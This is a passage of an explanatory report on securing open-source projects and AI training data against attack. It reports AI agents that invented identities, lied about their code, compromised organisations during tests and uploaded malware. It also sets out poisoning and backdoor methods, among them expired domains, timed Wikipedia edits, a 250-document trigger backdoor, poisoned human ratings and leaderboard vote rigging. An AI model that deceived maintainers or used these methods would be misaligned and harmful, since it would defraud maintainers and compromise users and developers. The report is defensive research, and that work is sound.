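| Fedora | A disrupted bug tracker | Missed reports of real security problems |

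None of these four agents is known to have put malicious code into a project's releases. The strongest evidence of damage by AI agents comes from other incidents. The Record reports that Anthropic's models compromised three real organisations during tests that mistakenly had internet access, and that one of its agents uploaded malware to PyPI. In February 2026, the hackerbot-claw agent attacked several projects through their build systems, without needing to gain anyone's trust.

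For most projects, the more immediate problem is therefore the demand on maintainers' time. This is still a security risk, because an overworked maintainer may hand control to a malicious contributor, as Collin did when he gave Jia Tan control of XZ Utils.

### Project rules on AI contributions

Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, and QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, adopted a ban in June 2025. In August 2025, Ghostty, a terminal program, began asking contributors to disclose their use of AI.

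Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, later released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted member has vouched for. GitHub also lets any project temporarily restrict activity to accounts more than a day old, or to people who have contributed before.

| Rule | What it does well | Can a project enforce it if an agent poses as a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Tells reviewers what to expect from honest contributors | No, because it depends on the contributor's honesty |
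| Ban AI-generated code | Lets maintainers close obvious cases without debate | Only when the code or account gives itself away |
| Require a human who understands the change | Discourages people from sending code they haven't read | Partly, if maintainers talk to the person live |
| Require somebody to vouch | Keeps out accounts that nobody knows | Yes, but an agent may earn a member's recommendation |
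| Restrict new accounts | Works automatically | Yes, but the agent can wait or use an older account |

Disclosure rules and bans mainly affect people who are willing to obey them. The Mythos 5 agent invented identities and lied about its code, so it would probably have lied on a disclosure form too. Guessing from the style of the code isn't a good substitute, because many honest programmers use AI and some people's own work is mistaken for AI output. A ban therefore risks excluding honest contributors and missing dishonest ones. However, it does let maintainers reject obvious cases without first proving that the code is faulty.

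Matplotlib's rule works well against a person who submits code without understanding it. It is weaker against an agent, which can write a fluent explanation of a change and answer follow-up questions. A live conversation is harder to fake, as investigators found when they questioned a supposedly Japanese developer by video. But live conversations take time, and many honest volunteers would rather not appear on camera. A project could reasonably require them only for people about to receive merge or publishing rights.

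Vouching would have hindered the Mythos 5 agent more, because it had no standing in the project and its only supporter was an account it controlled. Kai Gritun might have done better, since a maintainer who had merged a few good fixes from the account could easily have vouched for it. Projects can share their lists of trusted people, which saves work but lets one project's mistake spread to others. The list should also record what each person may do.

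A minimum account age of one day would barely have delayed an attack that lasted 34 hours. A minimum of several weeks would have stopped the agent from using accounts it had just created, but operators can create accounts in advance, and AISI's agents reused accounts left by earlier agents. Restricting a project to past contributors works better in an emergency, although it shuts out every honest newcomer. This restriction makes most sense for a few days, while maintainers clear a large number of unwanted requests.

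A project can also limit its review workload without knowing whether a contributor is human. For example, maintainers could set aside two hours a day for newcomers' changes. At 15 minutes each, they would review eight, and the rest would wait. An operator with 100 accounts could make the queue longer but couldn't force anyone to review faster. Honest newcomers would wait longer too, so maintainers might let an existing member move a promising change up the queue, though it should still get the same review as the others.

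## Protecting the build and the release

A build system may start testing the code in a stranger's pull request within seconds, even if maintainers don't look at the request for a week. If the machine that runs the tests can reach an access token, an attacker can use the pull request to steal the token without anyone merging it.

GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from tests of changes proposed by outsiders. The exception is `pull_request_target`, a privileged trigger for chores such as labelling. It is safe as long as the automation runs only code that the maintainers wrote. If somebody adds a step that downloads and runs the proposed change, perhaps to check its formatting, the outsider's code runs with the project's own permissions.

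An attacker may be able to compromise a build through the title or branch name of a pull request, without changing a file. Some automation copies that text into a command, and the machine may treat part of it as an instruction. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines won't see the attack.

### A small correction at PyTorch

AI projects often test their code on graphics cards, which GitHub's free machines lack, so they connect their own machines to GitHub. GitHub discards its free machines after each job, but a project's own machine may stay on between jobs, so a program that one job leaves behind can interfere with the next.

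In January 2024, the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski described how they had used this weakness to get into PyTorch's build system. PyTorch required approval only for first-time contributors' test runs, which is GitHub's usual rule. The researchers corrected a small mistake in the documentation. Once a maintainer had merged the correction, PyTorch's automation ran their code without approval.

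Their next pull request left a program running on one of PyTorch's machines. When a more privileged job ran on the same machine, they took the job's token and used it to get more secrets. They had enough access to tamper with PyTorch's releases, but they reported the weakness to Meta, PyTorch's main developer, without changing anything that users received.

The maintainer who merged the correction did nothing wrong, since the documentation needed it. The weakness was the rule that let anyone with one accepted change, however trivial, run programs on the project's machines. A project can instead require approval for every outsider's test run and erase its own machines after each job. Approvals take maintainers' time, and jobs start more slowly on a clean machine, but the protection is worth these drawbacks for a project that tests strangers' code on valuable or borrowed hardware.

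### Ultralytics and Amazon Q

In December 2024, an outsider opened pull requests to Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, with commands hidden in the branch names. The project's privileged automation ran the commands, which let the attacker tamper with the build cache, a store of files that the build system reuses. The job that built releases took files from the same cache, so version 8.3.41 contained a cryptocurrency miner. No reviewer had seen the miner because it wasn't in the project's source code.

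That version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. The maintainers replaced it with 8.3.42 before they had found the cause, so the replacement contained the miner too. Two days later, the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions using an old PyPI token that Ultralytics no longer needed but had never revoked. A release job that built everything from scratch would have kept the miner out of the first two versions, and revoking the token would have prevented the later uploads.

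In July 2025, Amazon released an official version of its Q coding assistant's extension for a popular code editor with an attacker's instructions in it. They told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The attacker had added them using a token in the assistant's build configuration that had too many permissions. Amazon took about a week to replace the compromised version. According to Amazon, a mistake in the attacker's code stopped the instructions from running.

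### From hackerbot-claw to Trivy

By early 2026, attackers could search for such weaknesses automatically. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, describes hackerbot-claw as an autonomous campaign that scanned public projects for unsafe automation and attacked what it found. The campaign compromised several well-known projects. At Akri, which connects small devices to computing clusters, a pull request added a command to one of the project's scripts, and the project's automation ran it. The malicious pull request that Datadog's screening tool flagged in February came from the same campaign.

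Robinson advises projects to keep the tests for outsiders' code separate from the jobs that publish releases, and to require review of any change to the automation. The advisory also suggests running automation only for trusted collaborators. The PyTorch case shows why a project should define "trusted" strictly. GitHub labels anyone with a merged change as a contributor, so the check needs to look for people the project has deliberately given rights.

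The campaign's victims included Trivy, Aqua Security's free program for finding known vulnerabilities in software. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* traces the later attack on LiteLLM to an access token that hackerbot-claw stole from Trivy in late February. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that on 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used Trivy's automation account to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on a Trivy component for GitHub's automation, so that projects set to use an old version would get malicious code.

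A security scanner is a valuable target because thousands of projects run it inside their build systems, often with access to their secrets. An attacker who compromises the scanner doesn't need to find a weakness in each of those projects.

### The March releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 AI services in the same way. A company that runs it as a shared server typically stores its access keys for all those services there, so one compromised server can expose every key.

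On 24 March 2026, TeamPCP published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, and 13 minutes later published another, 1.82.8. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM. The malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started on the computer, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, a written version of LiteLLM's public briefing, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses in the build: all its steps shared one environment, that environment held permanent passwords for publishing releases, and the security scan installed Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. A search for known vulnerabilities needs almost no secrets, but Boost Security found that the scanning job could reach more than 230, including PyPI credentials and the addresses of production databases.

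How the malware reached LiteLLM's secrets is less certain. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the scan always installed the newest Trivy, so it would have picked up the malicious version. But Boost Security checked logs from 19 to 24 March, found only the clean version 0.69.3 in the runs it sampled, and suggests that a developer's computer or another job may have fetched the bad copy. LiteLLM suspected a compromised PyPI account in its *Security Update*, written early in the investigation, while PyPI attributes the attack to a token that leaked through Trivy. Under all of these explanations, the attacker got a credential that could publish a release outside LiteLLM's normal process.

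The sources also differ on how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes, but PyPI, which runs the registry and recorded the uploads, gives 2 hours 32 minutes. In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The first of 13 reports arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI's staff quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later.

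PyPI estimates from these figures that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were set to use the newest version. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times while the malware was available, and the 119,000 installations of the malware are 46 per cent of that. The rest presumably came from people who had pinned an older version.

The attacker also tried to delay the response. A researcher posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and 61 minutes later somebody closed it from the account of the project's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia. Boost Security found evidence that the attacker controlled the account by then. Other accounts buried the warning under meaningless thank-you messages, which made up 293 of its 334 comments. Three-quarters of the 123 accounts involved were at least two years old, so a minimum account age would not have kept most of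 them out. Many appeared to belong to real developers whose logins the attacker had stolen.

PyPI accepts malware reports directly, so users could still report a malicious release while an attacker controlled the project's own page. A project should also have a way to warn users that doesn't depend on its GitHub accounts, such as a website with a separate login.

Australian police later charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). LiteLLM's problems continued after the arrests.

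### The October attack

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases, and signed container images (ready-to-run copies of the program and everything it needs). The project also stopped using permanent PyPI passwords. Seven months after the first attack, somebody used the new process to publish malware again.

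*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the project's own explanation, which replaced several mistaken theories from the first two days. The times below are in UTC and also draw on The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) and Park's Korean summary, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026).

| Date and time | What happened |
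|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM published a master key by mistake, removed it from view, but didn't revoke it |
| 10 October | An attacker used the key to get a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then stole two engineers' tokens |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker disabled restrictions and pointed the release process at a lookalike repository |
| 11:39 | LiteLLM's release process published the malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
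| 11:46 | It published the container images |
| 11:53 | The attacker began deleting records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantined the package, after 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 13:51 | LiteLLM withdrew the images from GitHub's container registry, after 2 hours 4 minutes |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM withdrew the images from Docker Hub, after 2 hours 33 minutes |

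LiteLLM had noticed its May mistake quickly and listed the key for revocation. Staff replaced the public version of the file, but anybody could have copied the key by then, and overwriting a file on GitHub doesn't reliably remove the older version. The key still worked 136 days later. Disabling a secret is the only safe response once it has been public.

The key gave access to a system LiteLLM used to run its own AI agents, which wrote code and opened pull requests. The system needed a GitHub token for this, and someone had given it the owner's token, which had full control of every repository, far more than the agents needed. GitHub issues this kind of token after the owner completes two-step login and doesn't ask for the second step again before sensitive actions, so anyone with the token could act as the owner without the owner's phone or security key.

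The attacker then used LiteLLM's build system to steal more secrets. On the evening of 10 October, they added temporary branches with automation that sent out the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Minutes later, they deleted the records of those runs. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before*, found traces of the runs after the October release. An alert about the new automation or the deleted records might have given LiteLLM 11 days to respond.

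The attacker first tried to change LiteLLM's release repository quietly, by proposing a change and getting it approved, but the repository's strict approval rules stopped this. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off, which left more obvious traces in the logs.

The malicious version stole passwords and keys from the computers it reached and left the attacker a way to run more programs on them. Martin reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Park points out that automated copying by other services adds to this number, so it isn't a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of publication, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

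The Docker Hub images stayed up longest partly because the attack happened before five in the morning in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. A project with users around the world should always have someone awake who can withdraw a release, even if that person can't publish one.

### Why two approvals failed

A LiteLLM release normally needs an authorised engineer to start it and a special account to approve it. That account works only from a physical device in the company's office. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish more often, letting any engineer start a release and any other approve it. The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the release and another's to approve it.

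The rule was meant to require two people, but GitHub could check only that there were two accounts. A rule that forbids people to approve their own releases has the same limit. It would have allowed the October release, which appeared to involve two different engineers.

Accepting tokens from any two engineers was also much weaker protection than it may have seemed. Suppose a project has ten engineers and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each one's token in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting two particular tokens is 0.25 per cent, but the chance of getting at least two of the ten is about 8.6 per cent. Even the higher figure understates the risk for LiteLLM, because the thefts weren't independent. The attacker got both tokens through the same build system, using access they already had.

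Restoring the office device would have stopped an attacker who held only the two engineers' tokens, but not necessarily this one. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token could also have removed the device requirement, and they think the attacker used two tokens mainly to avoid suspicious entries in the logs. The attacker would then have had to take another visible step, and only if somebody was watching might that have led to an earlier alarm.

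Hardware-bound approval is therefore most useful when no everyday token can change the approval rules. A project can reserve owner rights for an account that people rarely use and never connect to a tool. It can also send alerts about rule changes somewhere the owner's account can't silence them. These measures slow down legitimate rule changes, but those should rarely be urgent. LiteLLM wanted to publish faster that week, which is a common pressure, but making the device holder available more often would have been safer than removing the device.

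### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature on a release proves that a particular key or identity signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the file is harmless, that a person reviewed its source code, or that the rightful owner controlled the key or identity at the time of signing.

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system built, signed and published the malicious release in October. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the signature and origin therefore looked correct. Users who checked either one would have got the same result as for a safe release.

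Comparing the release with the public source code would have exposed the problem. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the source archive on PyPI with LiteLLM's public repository. The archive didn't match the commit the project had labelled as version 1.107.0. It was closer to a later commit, but five files had been edited, and one of them had an extra line, found in no public commit, that made the build include the attacker's folder.

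Four of the five edits also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so an alarm for any difference between a release and its public source would go off every time. A project can reduce these false alarms by making its releases match their source as closely as possible and documenting the exceptions. Comparing a release with its source could also have caught the extra script in XZ's release archive, but it wouldn't catch a backdoor that reviewers had merged into the public code.

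A provenance attestation also identifies the process that built or published the file. In October this was LiteLLM's genuine release process, but the attacker had altered it to fetch source code from the wrong place. A user's software would have to check which source the process used to catch this, and the record of that source would have to come from a part of the build system that the attacker couldn't change.

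LiteLLM has since changed how it signs releases. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust signatures from the old key only on images published before the October attack. Since 15 November, each release gets a temporary certificate tied to the release process, and a public log records the signature. This leaves no stored signing key to steal, and an attacker can't erase the public log as easily as LiteLLM's own records. But somebody who took over the release process again could still obtain a valid certificate, so the change alone wouldn't have stopped the October attack.

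### Which safeguards would have worked

Each safeguard in the table is judged on its own and with hindsight. The two waves of Ultralytics releases are counted separately because the attacker published them in different ways.

| Safeguard | What it would probably have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | All of these attacks, if it had covered the first job or token the attacker used | Nothing here, though a stolen token would still do some damage |
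| Short-lived publishing credentials | The second Ultralytics wave, and LiteLLM in March | The first Ultralytics wave, Amazon Q, and LiteLLM in October |
| Checking provenance attestations | The second Ultralytics wave, and LiteLLM in March if it had already been issuing them | The first Ultralytics wave, and LiteLLM in October |
| Hardware-bound release approval | None with certainty, though it would have made October harder | Direct uploads, poisoned builds and owners who change the rules |
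| Pinned dependencies | Both Ultralytics waves and both LiteLLM attacks, for users who didn't update at the time | Anyone who updated while the malicious version was available |
| A three-day delay before updating | Both Ultralytics waves and both LiteLLM attacks | Amazon Q, which took about a week to fix |

The PyTorch researchers published no malicious release, so their demonstration tests only the protections inside the project.

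**Least privilege** means giving each person, program and token only the rights it needs. It did best in this comparison because every attacker gained much more from the first success than they should have. A formatting check doesn't need to affect releases, and a vulnerability scan doesn't need a publishing password. LiteLLM's agents could have worked with a token that only let them propose changes to a few named repositories. With that token, the attacker could still have sent unwanted pull requests, but couldn't have turned off the rules for accepting them.

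Keeping permissions narrow takes work because people tend to add them when something fails and forget to remove them. A small project could start by listing every token its build system can reach, what each one can do, and who would notice if it disappeared. Tokens that can publish a release or change the project's rules deserve attention first. The list also makes it easier to revoke every token promptly after a leak. Prompt revocation might have prevented the October attack.

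**Short-lived publishing credentials** replace a permanent password with one that works only for a single release. In PyPI's version, Trusted Publishers, a project registers the repository and automation that may publish its package. When that automation runs, PyPI gives it a token that expires soon afterwards. This leaves no useful PyPI token on a developer's computer for a thief to steal.

Short-lived credentials would probably have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM, provided that the scanning job couldn't request a token of its own. They didn't help in October, because the attacker made the authorised automation publish the malware. They also help only if the project revokes its old permanent credentials. Ultralytics had already switched to short-lived credentials when the attacker used a forgotten permanent token for the second wave.

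Attestations can reveal a release that bypassed the usual process. The second wave of Ultralytics releases had none, unlike the versions before them, so anyone who checked would have had a warning. Attestations would also have helped in March if LiteLLM had been issuing them and users' software had refused packages without them. They will stop few attacks if every user has to check them by hand.

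**Pinned dependencies** keep a program on versions its developer has already chosen. For Python packages, this takes a lock file. PyPI warns that a plain list of package versions is not enough because it has no checksums, short values calculated from each file's contents. For container images, developers can request an image by its digest, which identifies its exact contents. A label such as "latest" can point to a different image every day, and in October it pointed to the malicious one for more than two and a half hours.

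Projects should pin the tools in their own build systems too. If the malicious Trivy did reach LiteLLM through its scan, pinning Trivy to an exact version with a checksum would have kept it out. A version label alone might not have been enough, since the attackers had changed nearly all the labels on Trivy's GitHub component. Robinson recommends identifying such components by the hash of a specific commit, which an attacker can't redirect to different code.

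A checksum only shows that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded. Somebody who updated a lock file at noon on 21 October would have recorded the checksum of the malicious LiteLLM release, and every later check would have passed. Pinned users are most exposed when they update, so pinning works best with a delay before adopting new releases.

**Delayed updates** give other people time to discover malware first. Python's two main installers can ignore any package published in, for example, the last three days. Every malicious Ultralytics and LiteLLM version was gone from PyPI well within three days. The method depends on somebody finding the malware before everyone else installs it. Upwind's researcher did this within half an hour in October. But in March, researchers at FutureSearch found the malware because a mistake in it crashed a computer, according to Integrity360. If the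 attackers had written it more carefully, a three-day delay might have been too short.

Waiting also leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer. On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM was giving its paying customers a private fix for a serious vulnerability and planned to publish the details on 27 October. A user of the free version who waited three days from then would have remained vulnerable until 30 October, while attackers could read about the flaw. LiteLLM says it distributes the most serious fixes privately first because AI agents can now turn a published fix into a working attack almost immediately.

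A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates but make exceptions for urgent security fixes. PyPI notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already skip the delay for security updates. For software that holds as many keys as LiteLLM, a person should confirm that the vulnerability affects them and try the new version on a machine without real credentials, so that a malicious release would have little to steal.

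People who installed one of the malicious LiteLLM versions had to do more than replace it. The October malware ran whenever Python started, and Python's usual installer is itself a Python program, so trying to install a clean version would run the malware again. Cornelißen advises rebuilding the whole environment and replacing every password and key the computer could reach. Finding no trace of the malware doesn't rule out theft, since restarting a container can erase the evidence.

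## Accepting training data and human ratings

AI projects take in far more text and images than code, and nobody reviews most of that data. A saboteur who can't get malicious code past a reviewer may find it easier to change what the model learns by submitting malicious data.

### Where strangers can alter a dataset

Open datasets mostly come from volunteers, editable websites, lists of web addresses and general web crawls.

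| Source of the data | What a stranger can change | When the change reaches the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer submissions | Their own entries | When the project accepts them |
| Copies of an editable site, such as Wikipedia | Almost any page | If the edit is still there when the site makes its copy |
| A list of web addresses | The file at any address they control | Whenever somebody downloads the files on the list |
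| A general web crawl | Their own pages, and comments on other people's | When the crawler visits, if later filters keep the page |

Image datasets are commonly distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million image addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage distributors from copying the images, so each user downloads them separately, perhaps years later. By then, some addresses may lead to different pictures.

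### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first to show how an outsider could reliably get chosen content into datasets of this size. The attack relies on web domains expiring when their owners stop paying. Anyone can then buy the domain and put new images at addresses already on a dataset's list.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or another dataset, COYO-700M, for $60. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and an attacker could already have bought 0.1 per cent of it for $1,000 on the day it was released.

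The researchers bought some of these domains and recorded who asked for the images, without serving any. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then tested whether so few images could matter by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent, and training an image-recognition model on it. The model mislabelled the targeted picture in 60 per cent of tests.

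Carlini and colleagues' other method used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but AI developers train on snapshots, complete copies that Wikipedia makes twice a month. Articles are copied in a regular order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it soon afterwards.

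"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" used 18 months of edit records to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles, and up to 25.3 per cent in other languages. The researchers made no edits themselves, and their estimates ignore the bans and edit limits that would stop anyone from changing so many articles. A few hundred edits would be much more realistic and might be enough for some attacks.

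After the researchers contacted the distributors, six image datasets began to include a cryptographic hash (a checksum that is very hard to forge) for each image. The most popular download tool also added an option to check the hashes. But three datasets released later in 2023 did not include them.

One reason may be the loss of data. A hash check fails if a file has changed at all, even through something harmless such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Requiring a match would have excluded 62 per cent of the available images.

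### How many documents a backdoor takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned training text it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

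The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They generally trained larger models on proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to Anthropic, which took part in the study.

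The backdoor didn't work reliably in models of any size with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Their share of the smallest model's training text was 22 times as large, but the backdoor worked no better in that model, so the extra clean text did not protect the larger models.

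The experiment tested a narrow behaviour. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure without further training, but an attacker could use it only to make a model useless in certain situations. The 72 models also hadn't gone through fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that turns a model into an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive it. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

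They also tried a more harmful behaviour, fine-tuning a model to obey dangerous requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

### What later experiments add

Experiments in 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but 250 is not a universal threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the general text that a model learns from first, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents. *SilentCall* (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs to test backdoors that make an agent use a tool without the user's knowledge.

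| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Running an attacker's command | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Running an attacker's command | About 500,000 | Worked on 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, depending on the trigger |
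| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden use of a tool | Fewer than 750 | Never worked |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden use of a tool | About 1,000 or more | Often worked |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance of success on any single attempt was lower. Their 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 longer ones, but had a much weaker effect. This suggests more complicated behaviours need more poisoned data, although the two studies also used different models and triggers. The 92.7 per cent figure is still worrying, because the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that could already be on a victim's computer.

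Bigger models were easier to poison in Hu's experiments, which went up to 4 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found the same for fine-tuning, using models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A comparable pretraining test at the size of today's leading models would be very expensive, and nobody has published one.

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model might learn nothing from a few poisoned examples alone, but learn a reliable backdoor when clean examples of the same task were added. The model learns from the clean examples to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Similarly, the backdoors in *SilentCall* mostly stayed hidden in normal use when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

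A large clean dataset helps against an attacker who only wants to make the model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the damage to models' ability to predict ordinary text depended on the share of poisoned data. It roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the share multiplies the damage by the same factor.

### Poisoning through public comments

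An attacker still has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in that data. They simulated the comments on saved pages instead of posting them on real sites.

Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the simulated comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the quality filters of an open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into the data. An attacker could do this with automated posting.

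But 250 comments would probably be much less effective than Souly's 250 documents, because the comments would contain only about 3 per cent as much text. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, whereas Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

Graf's team also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. When these made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent, so most of the effect had gone. Hu's backdoors survived similar training, possibly because fine-tuning data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to change how the model responds to it.

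### Poisoned ratings

Many developers train a model on human ratings in two steps. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rating can therefore affect answers that the rater never saw.

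*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), by Rando and Tramèr, describes how a malicious rater could plant a backdoor through the ratings used to train a model. The rater submits harmful requests containing a secret trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the safer one. The reward model learns to favour harmful answers when the trigger is present, and the main model learns to give them when it is trained with that reward model. Without the trigger, the main model continues to refuse harmful requests.

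Replacing human raters with automatic checks doesn't remove the risk. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of malicious data planted a backdoor even when training used a program to check answers and reward correct ones. It also describes an earlier attack in which poisoned ratings made a model's answers much longer whenever a trigger appeared, which would make the model more expensive to run.

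### Votes on public leaderboards

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena), the best-known chat arena, ask a question and vote on answers from two models whose names are hidden. The site uses the votes to rank models publicly. False votes can mislead people choosing a model. They don't change any model directly, but they may affect models that are later trained on the votes.

Hiding the models' names is a weak defence against vote manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In their simulation, moving the fifth-placed model up one place took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. The attacker would have needed to enter about 206,000 questions to cast those 3,127 votes, because the site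 picks the models at random and the chosen one rarely appeared.

An attacker can avoid some of this work by also voting in matchups between rival models, because a model's rank depends on its rivals' scores. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), by Min, Pang and colleagues, tested this method in a simulation with about 1.7 million real votes, where hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

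Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes and found that many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the same gain on LMArena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, could take up to 100,000. This is far more than Min's result suggests. The methods differed, and a model just below a group of close rivals is much easier to move, so no single number applies to every leaderboard.

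People can manipulate a ranking even with honest votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask every question in Hungarian. Fleisig and colleagues found that choosing questions this way could raise a model by up to 15 places. A site can reduce the effect by giving each language or subject a fixed weight in the ranking, however many votes it attracts.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

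Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments. There is very little documentation of malicious poisoning in real open datasets.

Carlini's team looked for earlier attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and were serving different images. They found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. Chatbot Arena's operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

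The clearest case of poisoned data in a real training set was deliberate and harmless. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers put 50 artificial conversations into its pretraining data, twice each, to study whether the behaviour in them would survive later training. The developers published all the examples.

Other people have tried to poison training data without permission. Slides from the IETF, an internet standards body, mention the *Journal of Astrological Big Data Ecology*, a website of fictional papers intended to mislead AI models and search engines. These papers may not have ended up in any training dataset or affected any model.

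People can also easily mistake other problems for poisoned training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who falsely claimed on a web page to be a champion hot-dog eater. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Training a new model normally takes much longer, so the chatbots had probably found the page through a live web search. Correcting or removing the page would fix this kind of error, but it wouldn't change what a trained model had learned.

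The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring. A backdoor is noticeable only when somebody uses the trigger, and few people are looking for one. Often nobody can check what a dataset originally contained, because its creators didn't keep the files.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps to stop | What it misses | Main cost |
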